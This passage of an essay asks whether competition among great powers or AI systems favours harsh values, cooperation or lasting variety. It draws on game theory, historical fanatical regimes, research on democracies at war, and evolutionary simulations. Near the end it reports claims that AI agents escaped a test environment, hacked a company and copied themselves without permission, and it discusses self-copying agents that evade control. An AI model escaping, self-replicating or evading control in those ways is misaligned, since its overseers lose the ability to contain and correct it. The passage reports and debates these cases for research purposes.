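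The guarantee is weaker when the larger side has a smaller majority. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour share a prize. Two of the players are partners who always choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, one of the partners wins the whole prize. If they split two against one, one of the partners and one of the three each win half. The three make up 60 per cent of the players but can never get more than half the prize.

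Minorities have no guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which everyone who chooses the most popular of many possible actions wins the prize. A majority can secretly agree on an action at random, which outsiders will rarely guess. The theorem also applies regardless of what the players want. If cruel powers began with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they could copy the strategy of the one humane power and keep their 99 per cent. At best, then, strategy-stealing preserves the mix of values the contest began with. That would be welcome if the first powers were mostly humane, and it would leave the original argument from diversification largely intact.

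Taylor also warns that copying is harder in practice than in the theorem, because the best action depends on where an agent is. A landlocked state can't directly copy the strategy of a rival that grew rich by controlling a narrow strait. It would have to find the equivalent for its own position, and it isn't obvious how.

### What humane powers can't copy

A humane power may understand a ruthless strategy perfectly and still be unwilling to use it. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with locust-like values, but he also lists several ordinary cases. Some agents have moral rules against lying, stealing or killing that their rivals may lack. Others have to look after human beings, who need food and clean air and can die in epidemics, while a rival made up entirely of machines would not have these weaknesses. A power may also use fewer resources if it doesn't care whether its values change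 over time, or if its values are easy to spread by persuasion. In each case, a humane power that copied its rival would have to give up part of what it was trying to protect.

For anyone worried about suffering, the most serious case is a strategy that causes it directly, such as using suffering workers. If the 99 humane groups copy a cruel power that relies on such workers, they keep their 99 per cent of the world, but the number of victims grows to a hundred times what it was when only the cruel power used them. Even if humane values survive or win such a contest, it could still be one of the worst things that ever happened.

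A power can also gain by not thinking about what it is doing. Carlsmith imagines an agent that adopts a strategy full of suffering and would be horrified if it stopped to reflect, but never does. This agent moves faster than a rival that reflects first, even though its values aren't cruel. Simple goals may have a similar advantage. An organisation can check whether it has met a target for steel production more easily than whether it has made people's lives better, and allies can agree on a steel target more easily too.

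People often reply that free societies have done well in competition so far. Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers about a century and only the political systems people happen to have tried. Some untried systems may be more competitive and much worse to live under.

Bad values can also put a power at a disadvantage, because they can come with their own rigid rules and weak points. A fanatical government may refuse to employ its best scientists because of their religion, and a sadistic one has to spend money on torturers that an indifferent one could spend on its army. When Carlsmith was asked after his talk whether the strategy-stealing assumption fails in favour of bad values in particular, he admitted that he had been free to choose whichever rival would cause good values the most trouble. He also says that sadists are not necessarily competitive. The failures of strategy-stealing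 therefore give more reason to fear indifferent powers than cruel ones.

### A game in which the tolerant side surrenders

Taylor's theorem requires a fixed total, but in war the total isn't fixed, because the two sides can destroy what they are fighting over. One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption devised a small game to show how much this matters. Two powers, A and B, compete, and at most one can win. Each values the possible results as follows.

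| Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would like to win but thinks a world run by B would still be fairly good. B sees no value in a world run by A. A starts with a button that gives whoever presses it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both sides. A can press it, surrender, or pass it to B, who then has the same three choices. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

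A's best choice depends on what B would do with the button. If B gets it, B will press it. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing.

A can work this out in advance. If A passes, B will press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A. If A surrenders, B wins for certain, which is worth 2 to A. A therefore surrenders, even though it moves first and has the same weapon as B.

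B doesn't have to make threats or be stronger. A gives up because it cares more about avoiding ruin than about who wins. If A were as intolerant as B and valued B's victory at zero, it would press the button and win 60 per cent of the time. A can't steal B's strategy without giving up the values that make it A. Better diplomacy wouldn't help either, since nobody presses the button and no other result would be better for both sides.

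The game is less alarming when the rival is cruel. A surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8, which is 60 per cent of the value of its own. If A expected B to fill the world with torture, it would value B's victory less than mutual ruin and would press the button. The game therefore favours stubborn powers whose rule others could tolerate. But A might misjudge B, and a cruel power would have every reason to pretend to be merely selfish.

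### How means become ends

The strategy-stealing assumption also requires the humane powers to stay humane while they act ruthlessly. They may not manage it. Carlsmith describes a pressure on agents to value for its own sake what they once wanted only as a means.

The Soviet secret police show how a temporary measure can become permanent. The Bolsheviks set up the Cheka in December 1917 as an emergency commission against counter-revolution. It outlasted the civil war and Stalin, and continued under various names until 1991. By then several generations of officers had built careers in it, and each had a reason to keep finding enemies.

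A government that does harsh things also has to explain them to its soldiers and schoolchildren, and it may prefer a heroic story to an honest account of hard choices. The next generation may then believe the story. Russian state propaganda draws heavily on nationalist history, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites polls in which Russians' approval of Stalin's historical role rose from 28 per cent in 2012 to 63 per cent in 2023. People in a wartime autocracy may be wary of answering pollsters honestly, but a rise that large probably reflects some real change in opinion.

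Advanced AI might stop competition from favoring some values over others. This would happen if agents were patient enough to put off acting on their values until the competition was over, and could build successors that shared those values exactly.

Those who doubt this reply that exact copies may not be the best successors. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to test each new design before trusting it with power. One that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip the tests, try more radical designs and send out colonies without worrying that they will break away. Britain's American colonies broke away, but they spread its language and much of its law across a continent, and a more cautious country might never have founded them. Even a small disadvantage from testing would add up over many generations. One supporter of this view puts the chance that competition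 will go on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30 per cent.

The pressure should be greatest at a frontier, where resources are unclaimed and there are new kinds of mind to try. It should be weaker in a settled world, where an agent gains less from haste. The whole effect depends on how much time and resources testing takes. If advanced AI systems could verify their successors with almost no effort, as they may be able to do with exact copies, the careful lineage would lose very little.

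It's also unclear that this kind of selection leads to harsh values. It favours agents that let their descendants' values change, and those values could become kinder as well as harsher. Fanatics would do badly, since they insist on passing on their creed unchanged. Competition between agents that keep adapting to each other can also settle into many different stable patterns, so the values that survive may depend on which agents were there at the start. Humans, for example, still have behaviour inherited from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. But the argument does imply that we can't rely on a humane power to come through a long contest with its values unchanged.

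### Fanatical regimes as competitors

Some regimes of the last century were ruthless in both values and methods, and their record shows how well the combination competes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. It attributes about 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics, or 69 per cent of the total. Some of this link between fanaticism and violence follows from the definition, which is the problem that Joyce and Fortna describe. The evidence on whether fanatics win is more informative, because the definition doesn't settle that question.

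Fanatics have been good at seizing states. Most who came to power led a violent coup or revolution, as Lenin and Mao did. Hitler's coup attempt failed in 1923, and he then used both elections and terror. Fanatics want total victory, will often die for it, and can use propaganda and terror against opponents who are divided and unsure of themselves. According to the essay, however, they may be only somewhat more likely than ambitious non-fanatics to attempt a coup, and AI could make coups easier for people who dislike bloodshed.

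Fanatical and authoritarian governments also put more of their resources into weapons. On average, full democracies spend about 40 per cent less on their armed forces than authoritarian states do. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its armed forces and nuclear programme, though many of its people are malnourished. But its economy is only about 30 billion dollars, so this comes to about 7.5 billion. A country with an economy of 2 trillion dollars could spend five times as much with just 2 per cent of its income.

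Regimes without moral limits have benefited less from lacking them than one might expect. Iran used child soldiers in human wave attacks during its war with Iraq, but after eight years the border was about where it had started. Nazi doctors and Japan's Unit 731 performed experiments that were certain to kill their subjects in agony, and neither Germany nor Japan gained a large advantage from them. One concern in the essay is that the future could be different if a regime could make digital minds more productive by making them suffer.

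Fanatics' certainty also leads them to make damaging mistakes. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused one of the deadliest famines in history. Islamic State wasted fighters defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy said a final battle would take place there. Nazi persecution of Jews drove out many of Germany's best physicists, some of whom then helped the United States build the atomic bomb. Contempt for "Jewish physics" also held back German nuclear research, though so did a shortage of money and a 1942 decision to prioritize other weapons.

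Such regimes can limit the damage by allowing clear thinking where they need it most, as the Soviet Union did to build nuclear weapons and Germany did to build the V-2 rocket. A fanatical state can also steal technology it can't invent. Soviet physicists did their own research, but they also had details of the American bomb from spies. If AI does most of the research in future, fanatical rulers may have to choose between systems that flatter their beliefs and systems that tell them the truth, and those who choose flattery should fall behind.

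Their most damaging weakness may be in making and keeping allies. Communists, religious fundamentalists and nationalists from different countries have good reason to distrust each other, and Hitler broke his pact with Stalin after less than two years. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. Yet the alliance that beat Germany included Stalin's Soviet Union, whose army did most of the fighting on land. Britain and the United States could work with almost anybody, and their flexibility helped one of the cruellest governments in Europe extend its power over half the continent.

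Fanatical regimes have been harder to remove than to outcompete. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the North Korean government has lasted since 1948. By the essay's count, only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan had clearly fanatical governments when it was published, with about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its income. Fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer the world, according to the essay, but fanatics could permanently hold a small part of a multipolar future. Even 1 per cent of the accessible universe would be enough space for astronomical suffering. Competition that keeps fanatics weak therefore does much less to protect the people they control than to protect everyone else.

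### Do democracies win their wars?

War between states is a direct test of which governments compete best. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined such wars since 1816 and found that democracies won far more often than other governments.

| Type of government | Wars won when it attacked | Wars won when attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Mixed regime | 58% | 40% |
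| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam give two main explanations. The first is that elected leaders expect voters to punish them for a defeat, so they start only wars they are likely to win, and open debate helps them judge which those are. The second is that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative and under better officers. Neither explanation requires democracies to be kind. A government that attacks only weak opponents will have an excellent record. The figures also leave out nearly all colonial conquests, because the defeated side did not count as a state.

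The advantage may also fade in long wars. Scott Bennett and Stam (1998) estimated that after about eighteen months, democracies become more willing than their opponents to accept a draw or a defeat. A ruthless opponent can therefore try to survive that long and keep inflicting casualties, much as North Vietnam did against the United States.

Critics doubt that the advantage exists. In *Democracy and Victory* (2002), Michael Desch argued that many of the wars were poor tests, because one side was much stronger or because democracies and dictatorships fought on the same side. In the fairer contests, the type of government made little difference. Alexander Downes (2009) objected that Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw and had counted states that joined a war later as if they had been in it from the start. When Downes corrected for both, democracies were no longer significantly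 more likely to win. Downes also argued that Vietnam runs counter to the idea that elections make leaders cautious. President Johnson escalated the war in 1965 despite serious doubts about winning it, partly because he feared that seeming weak would hurt him politically at home. Reiter and Stam have defended their choices, and the dispute is partly about how to classify a fairly small number of wars.

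Even on the critics' figures, democracies do about as well in war as dictatorships. That is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency for war to reward ruthless governments, but easier to reconcile with a tendency to reward ruthless methods, because democracies use those too. In a separate study of wars since 1816, Downes (2006) found that states are much more likely to attack civilians when a war becomes long and costly, and that democracies are at least as likely to do so as other states. During the First World War, Britain blockaded Germany's food supply as well as its arms, and hundreds of thousands of German civilians died of hunger and disease. The blockade continued for months after the armistice, while the Allies pressed Germany to accept their terms. In December 1918, while the blockade was still in force, Britain held its first general election in which women could vote.

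## When does competition reward cooperation or keep variety?

Democracies have held their own in war, so competition evidently doesn't always drive out governments that answer to their people. There are two general replies to the fear that competition makes every power harsh. One is that competition does make powers alike, but often by making them cooperative, in which case the correlation between them would be welcome. The other is that powers don't become alike, because a way of competing may stop working once everybody uses it. That would preserve the diversification argument, though it might also guarantee that some powers are always dangerous.

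### How cooperation can win

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whether or not its rival arms. That changes if the two states expect to face each other many times, because each can respond to a betrayal in a later round. A simple way to do so is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other side's last move. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to enter computer programs in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit for tat won.

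Suppose every round has the payoffs of the earlier arms game: each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both arm, and if only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. After each round, the game continues with probability w. Against tit for tat, a state that always holds back can expect a total of 3/(1 − w), while one that always arms can expect 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Always holding back is better if w is above 50 per cent.

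Cooperation can spread even in a population where almost everyone always arms. If w is 90 per cent, a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two players using tit for tat then earn 30 each, and two that always arm earn 20 each. When the two types meet, tit for tat loses the first round and arms after that, so it earns 19 and its opponent earns 22. Tit for tat never earns more than its opponent in a game, but a few players using it will still do better than the rest, who earn about 20, if more than about 9 per cent of their games are with each other.

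Repetition encourages cooperation only if the victim survives the first betrayal. If a state could conquer its rival by arming when the rival did not, and then collect 4 in every later round, betrayal would be the better choice however long the game was likely to last. Repetition therefore protects trading partners better than it protects states that fear a decisive first attack.

Reciprocity may also be more fragile than the simple game suggests. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) simulated players who could choose how much to give each other, with every gift worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. Generous players who raised the level of giving often took over at first. Once everybody was generous, small differences between their strategies hardly affected the results, so those strategies drifted. This allowed players who gave more than stingy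 partners did but less than generous ones to spread. Players who always gave a little less than they received then displaced these players, and cooperation collapsed. The results were almost the same whether each pair played 100 times or 1,000.

Competition between groups is another possible source of cooperation. A group with many generous members can beat a group with few, even though a selfish person may do better than generous neighbours. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, participants decided how much to contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group. Contributions rose sharply when groups competed, even though the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. Average earnings also rose.

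Group competition by itself does not reliably sustain cooperation over many generations. In the simulations by Efferson and colleagues, groups quickly became so similar that selection had little variation to act on. But when group members interacted repeatedly and groups also competed, cooperation survived under a wide range of conditions, because group competition gave generous groups just enough of an advantage to keep cooperation from collapsing. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, also combined selection within and between groups, and the strategy that came to dominate could contribute fully without letting cheats exploit it.

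The number of groups matters as well as their rivalry. Traulsen and Nowak derived a condition for group selection to favour cooperation:

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here b is the benefit of an altruistic act, c is its cost, n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. The benefit need only be 1.01 times the cost with 1,000 groups of up to ten members, but it must be 101 times the cost with ten groups of up to 1,000. A world of a few great powers has few, very large groups, so selection between them would do little to make their members altruistic. The formula leaves out courts, police and taxes, which large states rely on to get their people to cooperate. In the model in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, where players do return favours, cooperation in very small groups also increases with the number of groups, although the gains level off.

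### Millidge's conditions

Some of the values people most admire may have come out of the kind of competition that is supposed to destroy them. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, makes this case in the transcript of a talk from December 2025. Humans evolved under Malthusian conditions, and yet they are capable of love and kindness. Millidge's explanation is that friendship helps animals that need allies, while anger makes them punish cheats and envy makes them resist anyone who grows too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideals that they could teach, such as justice and honour. Liberalism, in this account, is a technique for getting people who disagree to work together, and the societies that adopted it outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. (Several of them also ruled colonial empires by force.)

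Millidge thinks a large population of competing AI systems might arrive at similar values, but only under certain conditions:

- **Roughly equal power.** No agent is so strong that it can ignore a coalition of the others.
- **Positive-sum dealings.** Agents can gain more by trading or working together than by fighting.
- **Memory and reputation.** Agents meet again and remember how others behaved.
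- **Communication.** They can exchange enough information to make plans and settle disputes.
- **Limits on deception.** They can usually catch and punish those who cheat.
- **Limits on computing power.** They can't work out in every case whether cheating would pay, so they rely on general rules, such as a rule against stealing.

A few great powers would meet some of these conditions easily. They have embassies and archives, so each can study how a rival has treated its allies over the past century. They can also improve their communications. Important messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the next year Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. But decisions about major wars come rarely, and a new leader may not feel bound by the last one's reputation.

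Equality of power is a less certain safeguard. Millidge points out that a power can be stronger than any one rival without being stronger than all of them together. Napoleon's France was stronger than any other state on the continent, but a coalition defeated it. Qin's neighbours could have stopped it in the same way but kept attacking each other, so rough equality makes a coalition possible but not necessarily likely.

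Great powers usually have something to gain from each other, though perhaps not enough to prevent war. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway. When powers compete for supremacy or unclaimed territory, one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. AI systems might have even less to trade. Humans want many things at different times, but a system that wants only paper clips would have few bargains to make with one that wants only staplers.

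Technology could make deception harder. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree to limit their missile launchers partly because satellites could count them, but satellites could not show what Soviet biological weapons laboratories were growing. AI systems that could read each other's internal workings might find cheating almost impossible. Millidge expects this to produce a great deal of cooperation, but also expects many moral values to disappear because nobody would need them.

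Of the six, the limit on computing power is probably the weakest among great powers. A government can put thousands of analysts to work on a single decision, so it has less need for unbreakable rules than a busy individual does. Highly capable AI systems could even calculate the best moment to betray every partner, although Millidge adds that they might find there is never a good time to do so.

One commenter on Millidge's talk argues that it doesn't take great intelligence to drop a rule once it stops being useful. As a child, the commenter learned to ask a parent for a lift, and gave up the habit almost at once when it no longer helped. Cooperation that people keep up only because it is useful could end just as fast. The commenter contrasts this with friendship that people value for its own sake, which can survive after it stops being useful. So even if competition rewards friendly behaviour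 among states, their rulers may not care about each other, and may not spare a partner who has become weak.

### Cooperation among the strong

In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), Tomasik describes a long trend towards cooperation in the history of life. Single cells combined into animals, insects formed colonies, and people formed tribes, cities and nations. Competition helped produce this trend because agents that return favours tend to do better than completely selfish neighbours. Tomasik expects such reciprocity to continue and grow stronger among powerful agents, but is much less confident about compassion for animals, or for simple digital minds that might be able to suffer, because they can't return a favour or punish an injury. Tomasik thinks humane concern for the powerless would probably fade if Malthusian conditions returned.

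In Millidge's account, everyone who benefits from cooperation has something to offer or some way to retaliate. Another commenter on the talk observes that competition has produced goodness mainly among humans of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other animals is a bad sign. Factory-farmed pigs, for example, belong to no coalition. If great powers converged on cooperation with each other, they could still all be indifferent to everyone else.

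Some altruism would probably survive. Tomasik accepts that altruists who plan far ahead can pursue power as hard as anyone, and considers an argument that selection might even favour them. Patient investors earn higher returns over time, so people who care about the distant future could end up with more of the world's wealth. But Tomasik doubts that altruists would gain much from this, because rich egoists also plan ahead, and would care about the far future for their own sake if they expected to live that long. Tomasik's starting guess is that altruists will be a minority, roughly as they are among today's elites.

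Cooperation may also lead separate powers to merge into one. Tomasik asks whether the trend that produced nations will lead to a world government. Millidge thinks empires have stopped growing mainly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes. An AI could send out copies of itself instead of generals, and several AIs might merge into a larger mind that combined their values. A commenter suggests that a member with 1 per cent of the bargaining power would get about 1 per cent of the weight in the combined goals, which implies that a being with no bargaining power would get none.

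Ending competition would not necessarily end suffering either. A united civilisation might simulate the evolution of life, including predators, or use minds that learn through pain. Even so, Tomasik is on the whole more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition than one with it.

### Altruism and war

Competition between groups can leave outsiders unprotected, and it can even reward cooperation in attacking them. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 members per generation. Every member was either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them. Altruists made sacrifices to help their whole group. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant outsiders. Only people who were both altruistic and hostile would fight, since fighting meant risking death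 for the group.

Inside each group, selection worked against both altruism and hostility because they left the individual worse off. But groups with more fighters tended to win their wars, and their children settled the losers' land. Neither trait could have lasted alone, but the two could spread together because hostility caused the wars and altruism helped groups win them.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant and selfish, only 4 per cent were fighters, and about a quarter of interactions between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds of people were fighters, three-quarters of interactions between groups were hostile, and 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation. The population could shift from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations.

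This is discouraging for the argument from diversification, because the 20 groups became peaceful or warlike more or less together, as the ten powers might under a common pressure. The warlike population was also more altruistic, so an observer who saw only how people treated members of their own group would have wrongly judged it the safer neighbour.

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they did not show that genes for these traits exist, and they note that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. Larger groups and more migration also weakened the effect in their simulations, so it should be less dangerous in modern states than in small bands.

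Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the theory implausible. They tested a cultural version, in which conflict changes what people want within a lifetime or a few generations. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who often fight their neighbours, people in a dangerous border area were more generous to fellow Nyangatom than people in a safer area several days' walk away, but they did not favour their own people over a hostile group any more strongly. In an American sample, people who saw the conflict between two groups as intense favoured their own side slightly more, but they were no more altruistic. The theory predicts that altruism and hostility rise together, and neither study found this. Neither could prove that conflict had caused the differences.

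Of the 111 Nyangatom in the study, 100 were what the researchers call weakly parochial towards the hostile group, meaning that they put their own group first but didn't go out of their way to hurt the other one. This attitude is closer to indifference than to cruelty, although most Nyangatom have suffered directly from the violence.

Efferson and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when members of two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played a gift-exchange game. People gave more to partners from their own group, and they tended to raise the level of giving with insiders and lower it with outsiders. In the researchers' simulations, this combination appeared regularly only when groups competed and their members dealt with each other repeatedly.

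If rivalry has the same effect on great powers, they would be most alike in how they treat outsiders, as Europe's slave-trading states were. A refugee, or a digital worker without legal rights, could expect much the same treatment everywhere.

### When success becomes a weakness

The other reply to the convergence argument begins with the variety of nature. Millidge gives the example of plankton, which exist in thousands of species even though they compete fiercely for light and nutrients in water that looks much the same everywhere. If competition always selected a single best design, we would expect to find only one species.

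Part of the explanation may be frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. A successful species is a large target, so its rivals and parasites evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and species with different weaknesses gain. Energy is also limited, so an organism can't be best at everything. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who drew attention to the puzzle in 1961, suggested instead that conditions in the water change before any one species has time to outcompete the others. Variety maintained in this way would shrink if the environment became stable.

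The standard model of frequency-dependent conflict is the hawk–dove game, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. Two animals want the same prize. A hawk fights for it until it wins or is badly hurt, while a dove displays its strength but retreats if attacked. In this example, winning the prize adds 2 to an animal's score and an injury subtracts 10. The table gives the average result for the animal on the left.

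| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

When two hawks meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, for an average of −4. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize. When two doves meet, each gets 1 on average.

If h is the proportion of hawks, the average results are:

hawk: −4h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 6h

dove: 0h + 1(1 − h) = 1 − h

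Hawks and doves do equally well when h is 20 per cent. If there are fewer hawks, they do better than doves and increase, and if there are more, they meet each other too often and decline. Competition therefore preserves both types, but a fifth of the population is permanently aggressive, and everyone is worse off than in a population of doves, with an average result of 0.8 instead of 1.

Ten great powers that dealt equally with each other would settle at exactly two hawks. If there were one, a dove could gain by turning hawk, and if there were three, a hawk could gain by turning dove. If each power instead had an independent 20 per cent chance of being a hawk, there would be an 11 per cent chance of no hawks and a 3 per cent chance of at least five. Frequency dependence removes both possibilities, because one power's aggression makes aggression less attractive to the others. This is good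 if disaster requires a majority of hawks, but very bad if a single hawk is enough.

Removing the two hawks wouldn't solve the problem for long. In a world of doves, the first to turn hawk would double its average result from 1 to 2, so new hawks would replace the old ones unless somebody changed the rewards.

In the hawk-dove game, the stable proportion of hawks, the players who fight rather than back down, equals the value of the prize divided by the harm from injury. If the harm is 10, raising the prize from 2 to 8 would raise the proportion from 20 to 80 per cent. Once the prize is at least as large as the harm, every player becomes a hawk and the variety disappears. A contest over a border province might therefore support a mix of aggressive and cautious states, while a contest for permanent control of the world could make them all aggressive.

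The rewards also change if players respect ownership, so that each fights for territory it holds but backs down on someone else's. Two such players never fight, and each averages 1. A hawk among them averages −1, because half the time it attacks an owner who fights back, so hawks can't spread. A firm convention about borders could therefore lead every power to the same peaceful strategy, but it would also leave a cruel government undisturbed inside its own borders.

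The game describes how players fight, and we may learn little from that about what they value. The same balance arises if all players are identical and each acts as a hawk one time in five. Their conduct then varies from one encounter to the next even though they share the same values, so the average across powers is no more humane than any one of them.

It's also doubtful that harshness towards the powerless becomes less profitable as it spreads. Hawks do worse when they meet other hawks, but a power that exploits captive workers loses little when its neighbours do the same, and might even gain from sharing their methods. Tomasik describes one limit on exploitation in nature, which is that not every organism can be a predator or a parasite, because there have to be victims. This limit does preserve variety, but only because the victims continue to exist.

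### Competition without a ranking

Variety could also last because no competitor beats all the others. In Carlsmith's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Whenever A becomes common, C has many opponents it can beat, so C spreads. B then spreads by beating C, and A spreads again by beating B.

Whether such a cycle preserves all three types depends on how much powers lose in defeat compared with what they gain from winning. In the simplest version of the game, if they gain more than they lose, the swings shrink until the types are evenly mixed. If they lose more than they gain, as in a destructive war, the swings grow. Nearly every power might then be of one type for a long time before another type took over, so people living in any particular period would see very little of the variety in history as a whole. A large enough swing could also eliminate a type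 for good. If C disappeared, nothing would be left to beat A, which would then eliminate B.

Biologists have seen competition both preserve and eliminate variety in bacteria. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied three strains of *E. coli*. The first makes a poison that kills the second. The third is immune to the poison and grows faster than the first because it makes no poison, but it grows more slowly than the second. On a still plate, where each cell competed only with its neighbours, all three strains survived. In a shaken flask, where any cell could meet any other, only the third strain survived.

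Great powers with worldwide trade and intercontinental missiles are more like the bacteria in the flask. If civilisation spread to many stars, conditions might again resemble those on the plate, since each settlement would compete mainly with those nearby.

### Harshness, cooperation or a mixture

The theories predict different outcomes because they assume different things about who can retaliate, how long the rivals expect to deal with each other, and whether a method still benefits those who use it once it is common.

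| Predicted outcome | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Convergence on harshness | Harsh methods pay however many rivals use them; victims can't retaliate; one betrayal can settle the contest; the prize is worth more than the cost of fighting for it |
| Convergence on cooperation | Rivals meet repeatedly and survive being cheated; they can identify and punish cheats; working together gains more than plunder |
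| A lasting mixture | Each type loses its advantage as it becomes common; no type is best against all the others; losses are too small or too local to wipe a type out |

A few great powers could fit all three rows at once. They might cooperate on trade because each can punish cheating, keep a mix of bold and cautious foreign policies because two bold powers are likely to clash, and all treat powerless people badly because nobody punishes them for it. The treatment of powerless people matters most for suffering on a very large scale, and it is where the theory gives the least reason to expect cooperation or variety.

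Competition might harm citizens less when there are fewer powers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can leave their citizens' welfare intact under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. But two powers provide very little diversification, so this benefit would mean giving up the protection that having many powers is supposed to provide. The benefit may also be limited to the competing states' own citizens. During the Cold War, living standards rose in both the United States and the Soviet Union, while the wars they fought or supplied in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions of people.

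## What happens when populations of AI agents compete?

Researchers can rerun a competition among AI agents to find out how much of the result was luck. They can't do that with history, where China's warring states ended up under one ruler and Europe's did not. They put a population of agents into a market or a game, let the successful ones multiply while the others disappear, then start again from the same point, perhaps with one rule changed. Most of these agents are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, with written instructions and a task. The results may also matter directly, since some future powers could be AI systems or depend on them.

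### Will AI systems evolve selfish traits?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are sufficient for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them survive and reproduce. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development already meets all three, because there are many models on the market, new versions descend from old ones, and companies with weaker models fall behind. He concluded that selection would favour AI systems over humans.

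The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. People turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals could breed, and companies, customers and regulators now choose AI systems that are helpful and obedient. They would expect selfish systems only if AI went feral, meaning that it reproduced without human supervision, and they agree that this could be a grave danger.

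Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. But they think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. They also argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which didn't affect how easy the animals were to control, whereas companies breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be.

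The two sides also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it, so hobbyists, platforms and criminals all do some of the selecting. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." Boudry thinks that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will be selfish, just as dog owners bred their animals in many directions. This is a version of the argument from diversification, and it too is weak if the breeders all want the same thing. Dogs became varied because some owners wanted sheepdogs and others lapdogs, but rival armies, or companies selling to the same customers, may all select for the same traits, those that help them win.

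Müller and colleagues add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either, and that present systems have no stake in their own survival. One reader objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape leads to evolution only if the agents copy themselves and some kinds of copy last longer than others. Boudry wants to prevent this too, and supports a ban on releasing agents that can copy themselves. Once such agents were loose, incomplete attempts to eliminate them would favour those best at evading control.

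### A market that charged by the word

Even if humans do the selecting, they may not get the traits they want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong.

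Each agent started with 1,000 units. If its balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and added a new agent, whose instructions were a reworded copy of those of one of the five most profitable survivors. They ran three versions of the experiment, ten times each:

- **Accuracy market.** A wrong answer cost 500 units.
- **Token market.** Every token an agent wrote (a token is a word or part of one) cost one unit, but wrong answers cost nothing.
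- **No selection.** Nobody earned or paid anything. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of others, also picked at random.

The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they couldn't plan a strategy. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
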